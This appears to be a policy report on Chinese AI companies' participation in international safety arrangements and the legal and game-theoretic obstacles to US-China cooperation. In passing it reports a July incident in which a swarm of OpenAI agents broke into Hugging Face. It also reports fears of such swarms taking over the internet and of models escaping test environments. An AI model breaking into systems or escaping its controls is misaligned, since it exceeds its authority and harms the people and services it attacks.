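Chinese companies are well established in the bodies that write technical standards. SC 42, the main international committee on AI standards, belongs jointly to the standards organisations ISO and IEC. It held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. Its members are countries, and company engineers take part through national delegations. The Standardization Administration, which issued the standard behind China's registration tests, represents China. An American organisation provides the secretariat, and the committee's first chair worked for Huawei. Companies can directly join the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency where Huawei and ZTE have long been active.

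Companies have a reason to attend standards meetings, since a standard that suits their products makes those products easier to sell. The US government also wanted American companies to take part, and wrote an exception to its export controls for standards work.

This kind of cooperation could help with safety in a limited way. Engineers from both countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident or how to run a test. But a standard on test methods doesn't define which results make a model too dangerous to release, and companies can usually ignore international standards unless a law or a customer requires them.

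### The network of AI safety institutes

Only governments can join the network of AI safety institutes. *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the mission statement published by Canada's industry department (ISED), describes the members as the leaders of national safety institutes and offices, who work together on research, testing and guidance. China's absence still affects Chinese companies because other governments are developing shared ways to test models without Chinese testers.

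The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Singapore. Some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting, but China was not a member. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, gives three explanations for this that observers discussed privately. Chinese bureaucracy may have been too slow to create an institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded countries, or Chinese officials may have worried about announcing an institute and then not being invited.

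China launched CnAISDA in February 2025, so the lack of an institute can't explain its absence from the group after that. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* listed the same ten members that December. By then they had renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. CnAISDA's launch makes it more likely that the existing members chose not to include China, though China may not have asked to join.

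The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had expected the US and its allies to be reluctant to admit the Chinese government. Its *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests admitting particular Chinese experts, university centres or technical organisations as associates or observers. That would let Chinese testers contribute without members having to decide whether to admit the government.

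China has accepted comparable invitations. The UK government asked the 30 countries invited to its 2023 summit to nominate experts for an international report on AI safety. Its *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members* lists Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as China's nominee.

### CnAISDA

Chinese scientists and former officials built CnAISDA so that China would have someone to send to these meetings. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the idea to the 2023 summit, where Britain and the US announced the first two AI safety institutes. In June 2024, several Chinese speakers at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. The next month, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai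 began setting up rival institutes.

The government eventually combined existing organisations into CnAISDA instead of choosing between them. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, introduced it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes. Safety comes before development in its English name but after it in its Chinese name.

DigiChina lists eight constituent institutions:

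- Tsinghua University, which supplies the contact address and many of the experts
- Peking University
- The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute that also develops models
- The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT, the MIIT research institute that tests Chinese models
- The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another body under the MIIT

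None of the leading AI companies is on the list, so an agreement with CnAISDA would not commit DeepSeek or Alibaba to anything.

CnAISDA can represent China abroad, bring experts together and advise the government, but it has no known power to make a company hand over a model or delay a release. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, it seemed to have no staff, research team or budget of its own. Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA didn't test models itself, although CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI did. Its leaders said it had government support, which Singer and colleagues found credible, but its exact relationship to the government was unclear.

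This makes CnAISDA an awkward partner for a government testing agency such as CAISI. Suppose CAISI found a method that made several Chinese and American models give useful help with a pathogen, and wanted to warn the Chinese developers. CnAISDA could pass on the warning, but CAISI would first need to know who would read it. Two of CnAISDA's eight institutions develop models themselves. BAAI is on the US Entity List, and CCID has a branch that provides services to the military industry. It isn't clear that anyone at CnAISDA could promise that all eight would keep the details secret.

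A network of existing organisations can still work as a safety institute. Canada and France also built theirs from existing organisations, and both belong to the international network of institutes. So CnAISDA's structure is a practical problem, but it can't be the main reason for leaving China out. A foreign agency could also work with a single CnAISDA member, as Singapore did with BAAI on red-teaming.

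### WAICO

China has also created its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Indonesia. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba.

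ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported that nine more countries had signed by mid-August. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight countries that signed on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. The Chinese government now counts all 38 signatories as founding members. Xinhua reported on 9 November that China was the first to ratify the agreement. It takes effect after three ratifications.

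Companies can't join the organisation because membership is open only to states, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. Member states make decisions through a council, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise needs a two-thirds majority. Companies may contribute money if the council approves and the contribution doesn't distort the organisation's purposes, but this gives them no vote.

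Chinese companies may still benefit commercially. WAICO's functions include matching supply and demand for AI among its members and encouraging open-source development. A government that joins to get cheap AI could easily become a customer of Alibaba or Huawei.

WAICO's safety role is much vaguer. The agreement covers only civilian AI, and one of its stated purposes is for members to address AI's risks together. Members may also coordinate rules and technical standards. Magliveras thinks WAICO could later produce binding principles, but nothing he describes would currently require a company to test a model or report an incident.

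Any such rule would also not cover American developers. Beijing would be accepting limits on Chinese companies that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't face, which gives it a reason to keep the rules light. In November 2026, China's ambassador in Washington publicly invited the US to join Waico, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. But ChinaTechNews had reported in August that Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries they could not belong to both the American and Chinese camps.

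*Regulating open source* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, treats WAICO as Beijing's attempt to offer developing countries an alternative to Western-led bodies. It also warns that China has abandoned many of the cooperation platforms it started. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, is even more sceptical. He argues that Beijing uses AI diplomacy mainly to raise its international standing. As evidence, he cites an official commentary on one of China's safety frameworks, which said the framework would win foreign trust and help Chinese AI expand abroad.

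Colville is probably right about the motive, but a government that wants foreign customers to trust its companies also has a reason to make them safer. That reason is stronger for failures customers would notice, such as leaked data, than for dangerous capabilities that only specialist tests would reveal.

### Meetings of experts

Unofficial talks have produced stronger statements on severe risks than most official ones. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior Chinese and Western scientists meet. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, is one of the main organizers. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping to build weapons of mass destruction.

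These statements don't bind any developer, because the scientists sign them as individuals. The talks matter more because of who takes part. Yao and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy expert who signed two of the first three statements, both later helped build CnAISDA.

Chinese companies take a more direct part in the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation whose AI safety programme has co-leaders from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025) lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax, but none from the leading American developers. Similarly, no Chinese developer is known to belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

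Some UN networks also have Chinese members but require very little of them. The UN University's *Private Sector* list for its AI network includes SenseTime, the facial recognition company. A research centre at Fudan University is a founding member of a network that helps developing countries build AI skills, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026).

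### Why companies are absent

Public evidence rarely shows whether a company stayed out of an arrangement because it wasn't invited, a law prevented it from joining, the Chinese government didn't allow it, or it wasn't interested.

| Arrangement | Chinese companies taking part | Likely reason for absence |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI | The organisers did approach Chinese companies. Beijing's wishes and lack of interest are both possible |
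| Frontier Model Forum | None known | Unclear, with no public invitation or application |
| EU code of practice | None on the August 2025 list | No invitation needed. Beijing's wishes and lack of interest are both possible |
| G7 reporting framework | None in the first reports | Same as for the EU code |
| India summit commitments | None announced | Perhaps not invited, or deterred by the date |
| Standards bodies | Many | None to explain |
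| Network of AI safety institutes | Companies can't join | For China itself, probably no invitation |
| WAICO | Companies can't join | None to explain |

Law only partly explains which arrangements Chinese companies have joined. None of the arrangements open to companies is known to ban Chinese ones, and US export controls don't stop US and Chinese companies from signing the same statement. The controls become a problem when members want to exchange controlled technology with an organisation on the Entity List.

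The Chinese government is not publicly known to have forbidden any company to join an international safety arrangement. Three start-ups signed the Seoul commitments without any known punishment, so there was probably no general ban in 2024 or early 2025, though this may have changed since. The travel controls reported in 2026 could keep a company's staff away from a meeting, and the organisers would not be able to tell this from a lack of interest.

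Alibaba has more to gain from signing the EU code than DeepSeek does, because it runs a cloud business with data centres in Germany. If Chinese companies stayed out only because they had little business in Europe, Alibaba should have been among the first to sign. Its absence from the August 2025 list of signatories is slight evidence against that explanation, though Meta also refused to sign and had even more business in Europe.

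If organisers published the names of the companies they invited and allowed them to sign remotely, observers could at least rule out a missing invitation or a refused travel permit as the reason for a company's absence.

### What Chinese companies have agreed to

Chinese developers have clearly met only the first of the five requirements an arrangement can have, signing a statement. Like the other Seoul signatories, Z.ai also promised to publish a safety framework, but it hadn't done so two years later. No Chinese developer is known to have joined an international arrangement for reporting AI incidents, or to have agreed to let a foreign government test its models before release.

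The Seoul commitments include the hardest requirement, holding back a model, but Z.ai has not published any thresholds at which it would do so. Z.ai decided on its own to delay GLM-5.3. Tencent has not signed the Seoul commitments, so it could stop publishing outside evaluations like those for Hy4 without breaking a promise to anyone abroad.

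## Why is agreement with Chinese companies expected to be harder?

Americans who want limits on AI development often expect Chinese companies to join last, if at all. The best-known recent plan is in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026). He proposes placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then reaching an agreement among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments, but only "to the extent this is possible".

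Some of the obstacles would exist between any two rivals, while others arise because the companies answer to different governments. A theory of cooperation that three OpenAI researchers published in 2019 helps distinguish the two kinds.

### What makes rivals hold back

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that competition can push AI companies to do less safety work than they would like. A company that cuts its testing can release sooner, so its rivals cut theirs to keep up. If they all do this, they end up in much the same order but with riskier products. The argument assumes that being first is worth at least moderately more than being second.

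Cooperation here means that each company keeps up an acceptable level of safety work, which can include delaying a model. The companies still compete on everything else. Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make this more likely:

- **High trust.** Each company thinks the other will probably hold back too.
- **Shared upside.** Both gain a lot if both hold back.
- **Low exposure.** A company that holds back alone doesn't lose much.
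- **Low advantage.** A company that proceeds alone doesn't gain much.
- **Shared downside.** Both do badly if neither holds back.

An example with invented numbers shows how the conditions work together. Two companies each have a powerful new model and must decide whether to hold it back for more testing. The table gives the value of each outcome to one company, and the other company's values are the same.

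| | The other holds back | The other proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **It proceeds** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other company holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and proceeding is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good as proceeding when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or when *p* is at least 2/3.

Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. If a company is sure the other will keep the agreement, it does better by keeping it too, because a payoff of 4 is better than 3. The danger is that each proceeds because it doubts the other. If proceeding alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which proceeding is the better choice whatever the other does. More trust wouldn't help then, and someone would have to change the payoffs.

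In the stag hunt, too, negotiators can work on the payoffs as well as on trust. Each company must think the other is at least 2/3 likely to hold back, but shifting any one of the four payoffs by one point in favor of holding back lowers that threshold to 1/2. Negotiators could, for example, raise the reward for holding back together from 4 to 5, cut the gain from proceeding alone from 3 to 2, or convince both companies that an unrestrained race is worth 1 and not 2.

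### Two American companies, or one American and one Chinese

A US-Chinese pair does worse than an American pair on most of the five conditions, but not on all of them.

| Condition | Two US developers | A US and a Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Published safety frameworks show when a company weakens a promise | Most Chinese developers have published no thresholds, and either government may interfere |
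| Shared upside | More time for safety work, with both companies near the front | The same safety benefit, but the Chinese company may be stuck in second place |
| Exposure | Customers move to a domestic rival | Customers move abroad, and the company's own country may lose ground |
| Advantage | High, because the leaders are close together | Lower for the US leader, but high for a Chinese company that wants to catch up |
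| Shared downside | Several chief executives say publicly that they fear losing control of AI | Experts mostly agree on the risks, but the two governments describe them differently |

Several American developers have weakened their pledges to pause, but their rivals could see the change. A US company has much less information about a potential Chinese partner, since even Z.ai had not published its promised safety framework two years after the Seoul summit.

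Askell and colleagues point out that when a company visibly trusts its rival more, the rival has a reason to do the same, and that a visible loss of trust spreads in the same way. Between American and Chinese developers, trust seems to be shrinking through this process. American companies share information to catch Chinese rivals copying their models, and China reportedly requires top researchers to get permission before going abroad, which leaves fewer chances for the two sides to meet.

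The fourth condition partly favours agreement between US and Chinese companies. Companies that are close in capability have the most to gain from cutting corners, so two American leaders may tempt each other more than a distant Chinese rival tempts either of them. But a company that is behind is tempted to keep going while the leaders pause. If the American leaders stopped for three months and Moonshot kept improving at the same rate, it would almost catch up.

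The companies may also have little time to build trust. Cooperation is easier when rivals deal with each other repeatedly, because each can punish the other for cheating. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once. Amodei wants to slow down mainly because AI has begun to speed up its own development. If he is right about that, the developers will have fewer chances to learn whether they can rely on each other.

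The two countries' views of the shared downside are closer than their public arguments suggest. Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently, according to Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, quoted in Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Chinese policymakers nevertheless tend to see AI as governable, and since early 2026 they have pushed for its use in every industry. A developer that shares their confidence will find an unrestrained race less alarming. If it values such a race at 3 instead of 2, it will hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 3/4 probability that the other company will hold back too.

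### When a government has to consent

So far, each company in the example has made its own decision. Now suppose that the Chinese company also needs its government's consent. If the company is 90% likely to be willing to hold back and the government is 70% likely to consent, the American company should expect a 63% chance (0.9 × 0.7) that the Chinese company holds back. This is just under 2/3, so the American company proceeds and the agreement fails, even though the Chinese company was very probably willing to keep its word.

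If the chance of consent rises to 0.95, the result is 0.855 and the agreement holds. The break-even point for this company is about 0.74. A fairly small change in how Americans judge Beijing's intentions can therefore determine whether they make a deal, even if the company stays the same.

Nobody has measured these probabilities. The Manus case shows that Beijing will overrule a private AI company, but that case concerned a foreign takeover. Beijing has not publicly forced a developer to release a model the developer wanted to delay, and it let Z.ai hold back GLM-5.3 for two weeks.

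A Chinese company also has to ask whether Washington would let a US developer hold back. The US government has forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and it threatened to compel Anthropic to provide services to the military on terms the company had refused. If a Chinese developer sees a 90% chance that Anthropic is willing to hold back, but only a 70% chance that the White House would allow it, the chance that Anthropic holds back is again 63%.

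Two American companies also need their government's consent, but they share one government. If it tells both to keep going, neither is left waiting while the other moves ahead. In a US-Chinese pair, one government can overrule its company after the other company has slowed down. Involving two governments creates this disadvantage even if both are equally reliable.

### How central control could help

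A government with the power to stop a company from keeping its promise can also force the company to keep it. Suppose a Chinese developer does not want to hold back, but there is an 80% chance that Beijing will order it to and a 95% chance that it will obey if ordered. The chance that it holds back is then 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%, which is enough for an agreement. An American company that is 60% likely to keep a voluntary promise would not be reliable enough.

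Central control helps even more when an agreement has to cover many companies. Fifteen Chinese organisations have published very large models of their own since the start of 2025. If each were 90% likely to hold back and decided independently, the chance of all 15 holding back would be only about 21%. This estimate is too low, because companies influence one another, but getting 15 separate promises is clearly harder than getting one order that applies to all of them.

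A little evidence for this argument comes from 2023, when Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules. The regulator didn't need to persuade each company that waiting was in its interest, and no company had to worry that a domestic rival would launch first.

The other evidence comes from American industry. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme in which chemical companies regulate themselves, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants on behalf of the companies that run them. The nuclear scheme is generally considered more successful. One possible reason is its agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can monitor the programme and impose meaningful penalties.

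In both cases, though, the government wanted the companies to be careful. Central control would replace an American developer's doubts about individual Chinese companies with a larger doubt about the government. The developer would have to trust Beijing to want the limit now and to keep wanting it after a bad year for the Chinese economy. It would also have to trust Beijing not to secretly exempt a favoured lab, which outsiders might struggle to detect.

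China also does not always apply its rules evenly. Local governments allowed driverless taxis and delivery drones to develop much faster than national regulation, and a city that hosts a leading AI lab might be as lenient. The 95% chance of obedience in the example may be about right for a direct order from Beijing to a famous company, but it is probably too high for a general policy that local officials have to enforce.

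A promise that Beijing supports could be firmer than what American companies have offered so far, because the American promises are voluntary. But Congress could require American developers to hold a model back, which would also be firmer than a voluntary promise. Such a law might be harder to drop quietly than a Chinese administrative order, since changing it would take a public vote.

### The September 2026 proposals

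On 9 September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic over fears that the company was acting irresponsibly. In his essay, published three days later, Amodei said that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Under this approach, which he called "pacing", companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He said this did not mean halting training or technical progress.

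He cited AI's growing role in its own development and the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for anyone else.
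2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said that some of this would need government help because of legal obstacles.
3. The US and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei opposed an American slowdown that left Chinese labs free to advance. He wanted to keep the limits on chip sales to China and act against smuggling, model theft and unauthorised distillation. He argued that widening the American lead over the next three to five years could give both sides more room to negotiate limits later. They could begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself might follow.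 He considered a full global pause unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

Two of Amodei's main rivals supported him within hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced and also promised to admit independent evaluators, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026). Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right".

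*From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Musk reshared a July interview in which he had proposed that AI developers give competitors access to their models before release to check for security risks. This would be hard to extend to Chinese companies, because it would give them access to unreleased American models while the US government is trying to stop them from copying the released ones.

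Other American executives were less enthusiastic. Within days, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported a split over a coordinated slowdown. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reported that it was also unclear whether antitrust enforcers would allow one.

### How Beijing and Washington answered

Chinese state media treated the essay as an attack. The Global Times, a nationalist newspaper, called Anthropic's position a "Cold War playbook" and said its true purpose was to curb China's AI development. China Daily described the support from Altman and Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared the three companies to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, was milder, saying that fearmongering and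 confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI and calling for open and inclusive development.

These answers came from the government and its newspapers, so they don't show what Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot would have accepted. A Chinese company that privately liked part of the plan would have had little reason to contradict the foreign ministry in public.

President Trump was also hostile to calls for safety rules. He told reporters that "negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (WYSO, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) notes that this was the third time in three days that he had pushed back against such calls. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the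 US would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate, and he preferred to let the companies take the lead.

David Sacks, co-chair of Trump's council of science advisers, told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and said they didn't need anyone else's permission. This was fair for the first of Amodei's steps, and Anthropic had already acted on it. It doesn't work for the second step, because a company that slows down alone gets the worst payoff in the example, and companies that slow down together may be breaking antitrust law.

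On 23 September Amodei and Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared international rules. Altman said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Trump told the General Assembly that week that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, before meeting President Xi Jinping, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A few hours later Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain under human control.

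On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, Trump did support one set of safety promises when he and six companies signed the voluntary White House accord on monitoring and audits (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies were the five main American developers and the chip maker Nvidia. They agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord is much closer to Amodei's first step than to his second, because none of its reported terms limits how fast a company may advance.

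### Does the US distrust Beijing's promises, or its power?

Americans most often explain the difficulty of a wider agreement by citing distrust of Beijing, which can mean fear that China would break its promise or fear that it would have powerful AI at all. Better ways of checking compliance could reduce the first fear but not the second.

In September, Amodei doubted that anyone could verify a global pause. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and described the third step as seeking coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

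He and others argue that a bigger American lead would make a deal more likely. In two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic expects engagement with China on safety to be most likely to succeed if the US defends its advantage in computing power. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also want to extend the lead, to buy time for managing risks and to increase American leverage in negotiations. The theory partly supports them, because a leader with a comfortable margin has less reason to cut corners on safety.

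Amodei warned of a catastrophic swarm within 6 to 12 months, but his strategy for getting better terms from China takes three to five years. Any broad limit on Chinese developers might therefore come years after the danger that he says makes it necessary. Evaluators and agreements among democracies could help sooner, and he told the Security Council that countries could begin with small agreements.

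### Is safety a pretext?

Chinese officials know that Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead because he says so openly. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting the democracies' advantage to be "as large as possible", to give them room to slow down. To Chinese officials, this looks like an offer to discuss limits after China has fallen further behind. Loosening the chip controls was one of Xi's main requests that month, according to Roytburg, but Amodei's plan would tighten them.

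Some Americans were suspicious too. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observed that the company asking for a slowdown was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Sacks said the companies' motives weren't purely altruistic, since they could face huge legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

However, a company can want both safety and an advantage. Anthropic agreed to admit evaluators before any competitor did, which would be odd if its concern about safety were invented. Altman said he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. The Chinese critics are right that the plan would preserve an American lead, but they have much less evidence that safety is only an excuse for preserving it.

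Chinese officials also have security worries. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure. Slower progress at those two companies would reduce that threat, so Beijing had some reason to accept the proposal, but the chip controls attached to it made it much harder to accept.

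### The company that is behind

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that the US must be ready to threaten to throttle China to get an agreement that binds both sides.

The prospect of being fixed in second place can remove a follower's reason to slow down. In the earlier example, suppose this prospect lowers the value the follower places on a joint slowdown from 4 to 3. Proceeding while the leader slows down is also worth 3, so the follower would gain nothing by slowing down even if it were certain the leader would. If it had any doubt, it would do better to proceed.

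The form of the limit can change this. A limit on the speed of AI development that applies equally to all companies keeps the gap as it is. A rule that no model may exceed a certain level of capability until it passes a safety test would stop the leader first and let the follower catch up to that level. Chinese companies are therefore likely to prefer a capability limit, while American companies that want to keep their lead are likely to prefer a speed limit.

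Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both run US developers that trail the leaders, but they responded differently. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, though only in a three-word post that committed him to nothing, while Roytburg gives Zuckerberg as an example of an executive who didn't support the plan. Trailing makes a company less likely to accept a slowdown, but doesn't rule it out.

### The American refusal

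The US government's refusal to be bound is enough to explain why no binding agreement followed in September. Washington would not have signed even if Beijing had accepted every limit in the essay. No government had proposed a slowdown to China, and Chinese companies never had to decide whether to join one. The lack of an agreement is therefore weak evidence that they would have refused.

The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called on the US and Chinese governments to discuss pacing at their September talks. The US proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents related to national security. Notification would require much less of companies than a delay would, and Trump could support it without accepting any limit on American developers.

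The American position could change quickly, perhaps with a new president or a serious accident. Even then, a Chinese company would still be behind and would want to know what it gained by staying there. Negotiators who dealt only with trust and verification would have no answer.

### Agreements that need less trust

The theory suggests starting with promises that developers would lose little money by keeping and make little by breaking. A promise not to help people make biological weapons is a good candidate, because a developer loses few customers by refusing requests for this help and gains few by answering them when its rival doesn't.

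If being the only one to keep the promise in the example were worth 1 instead of 0, and being the only one to break it were worth 2 instead of 3, each company would need only a 1/3 chance that the other would keep the promise. The Chinese company whose probability was 0.63 failed the original test but would easily pass this one.

However, the promise would burden Chinese developers that publish their weights more than their American partners. Users can remove a model's refusals, so these developers would have to either leave the dangerous knowledge out of the model, which could make it worse at legitimate biology, or keep the weights private and give up the main way they have won users abroad.

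## Which laws restrict cooperation between US and Chinese companies?

No law in either country bans American and Chinese AI developers from cooperating on safety, but laws do restrict particular acts, such as sending technology abroad, moving data out of China, investing in the other company or agreeing with a competitor to hold a product back. Two companies can sign a joint statement without doing any of these. More useful cooperation is legally harder, for example if OpenAI and Z.ai wanted to test whether each other's unreleased models would help someone make pathogens.

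### The Entity List

An American company needs a licence to send goods, software or technology covered by US export rules to any organisation on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Officials from several departments can add an organisation to the list by majority vote, but they must agree unanimously to remove one. For many of the Chinese organisations listed, Commerce starts by presuming it will refuse a licence.

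Commerce added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, to the list in January 2025, saying that its research helped to modernise China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to sign the Seoul commitments. In March 2025 Commerce added BAAI, a Beijing research institute that is one of the eight institutions in CnAISDA. Huawei was already on the list, as were SenseTime, iFlytek and Hikvision, which were added over surveillance in Xinjiang. A June bulletin from Shenzhen's trade promotion centre (2026) reported that Commerce had put off adding more than a hundred other Chinese companies.

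US export rules don't cover information that anyone can get, such as published research, open weights and public test results. But OpenAI would need a licence to send Z.ai the weights of a closed model or the private software it uses to run a biology test. A bare score probably doesn't count as controlled technology, but it wouldn't help Z.ai much. OpenAI could avoid needing a licence by publishing the whole test, but that would give everyone a list of good questions about making pathogens.

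The list restricts what Americans send, so US law lets Z.ai send its own results to OpenAI. Conversations can also count as exports. Showing controlled source code to a Chinese citizen in San Francisco can be an export to China even if no file leaves the building. A visiting tester who only types questions into a model poses much less of a legal problem than one who needs to read its code.

The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026, according to CISTEC (2026), a Japanese organisation that follows export controls. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that the Pentagon can't contract directly with listed companies. From 30 June 2027 it also can't buy goods or services they produce. A private American lab may still work with Alibaba, but a lab that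 sells to the Pentagon has a reason to avoid working with it.

China responded two weeks later by banning exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American companies. The ten included aerospace, drone and rare-earth firms, but China could use the same power against an AI developer.

### Chips and investment

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries generally need licences too. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider, case by case, sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200.

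For years these rules restricted chip sales much more tightly than rentals. A Chinese developer could often rent time on Nvidia chips owned by a Malaysian company, because no chip was exported to the developer. The Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that a cloud provider might still need a licence if it knew the customer was training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A US rule of 16 November 2026 deals with access to controlled chips abroad.

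Safety work can unintentionally raise issues under the chip controls. If an American lab gives Chinese researchers accounts on its cluster to run a joint test, it gives them access to controlled hardware, so it would need to check the rules first, even if the test took one afternoon. The companies could avoid the problem by each running the test on their own computers and comparing the results.

US Treasury rules in force since January 2025 prohibit Americans from investing in Chinese developers of models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, or 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The rules cover joint ventures and purchases of shares, so they affect cooperation only if it involves shared ownership.

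The largest Chinese models used about 2 × 10^25 operations, according to Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk (2026) cites, so their developers are over the limit. Congress put the outbound investment restrictions into statute in December 2025 (Global Times, *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*). A jointly owned testing company would therefore be a bad idea. A contract between two independent companies, or a fee paid to a nonprofit, normally gives neither side a stake in the other and so avoids the investment rules.

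### Antitrust law and agreements to delay

Export controls hardly matter if a US and a Chinese company only agree to wait, because nothing crosses a border. Antitrust law is a serious constraint on such an agreement, and it applies just as much to one between two US companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of the reasons for them. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Companies that break the law face criminal fines, and their customers can sue for three times their losses.

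Nobody knows how a court would treat an agreement to delay AI work for safety reasons. In the closest Supreme Court precedent, from 1978, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.

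The law restricts cooperation between competitors partly because agreements presented as serving the public can protect companies from having to improve. In 1969, for example, the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls for cars through an arrangement they had presented as cooperation on cleaner air. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt.

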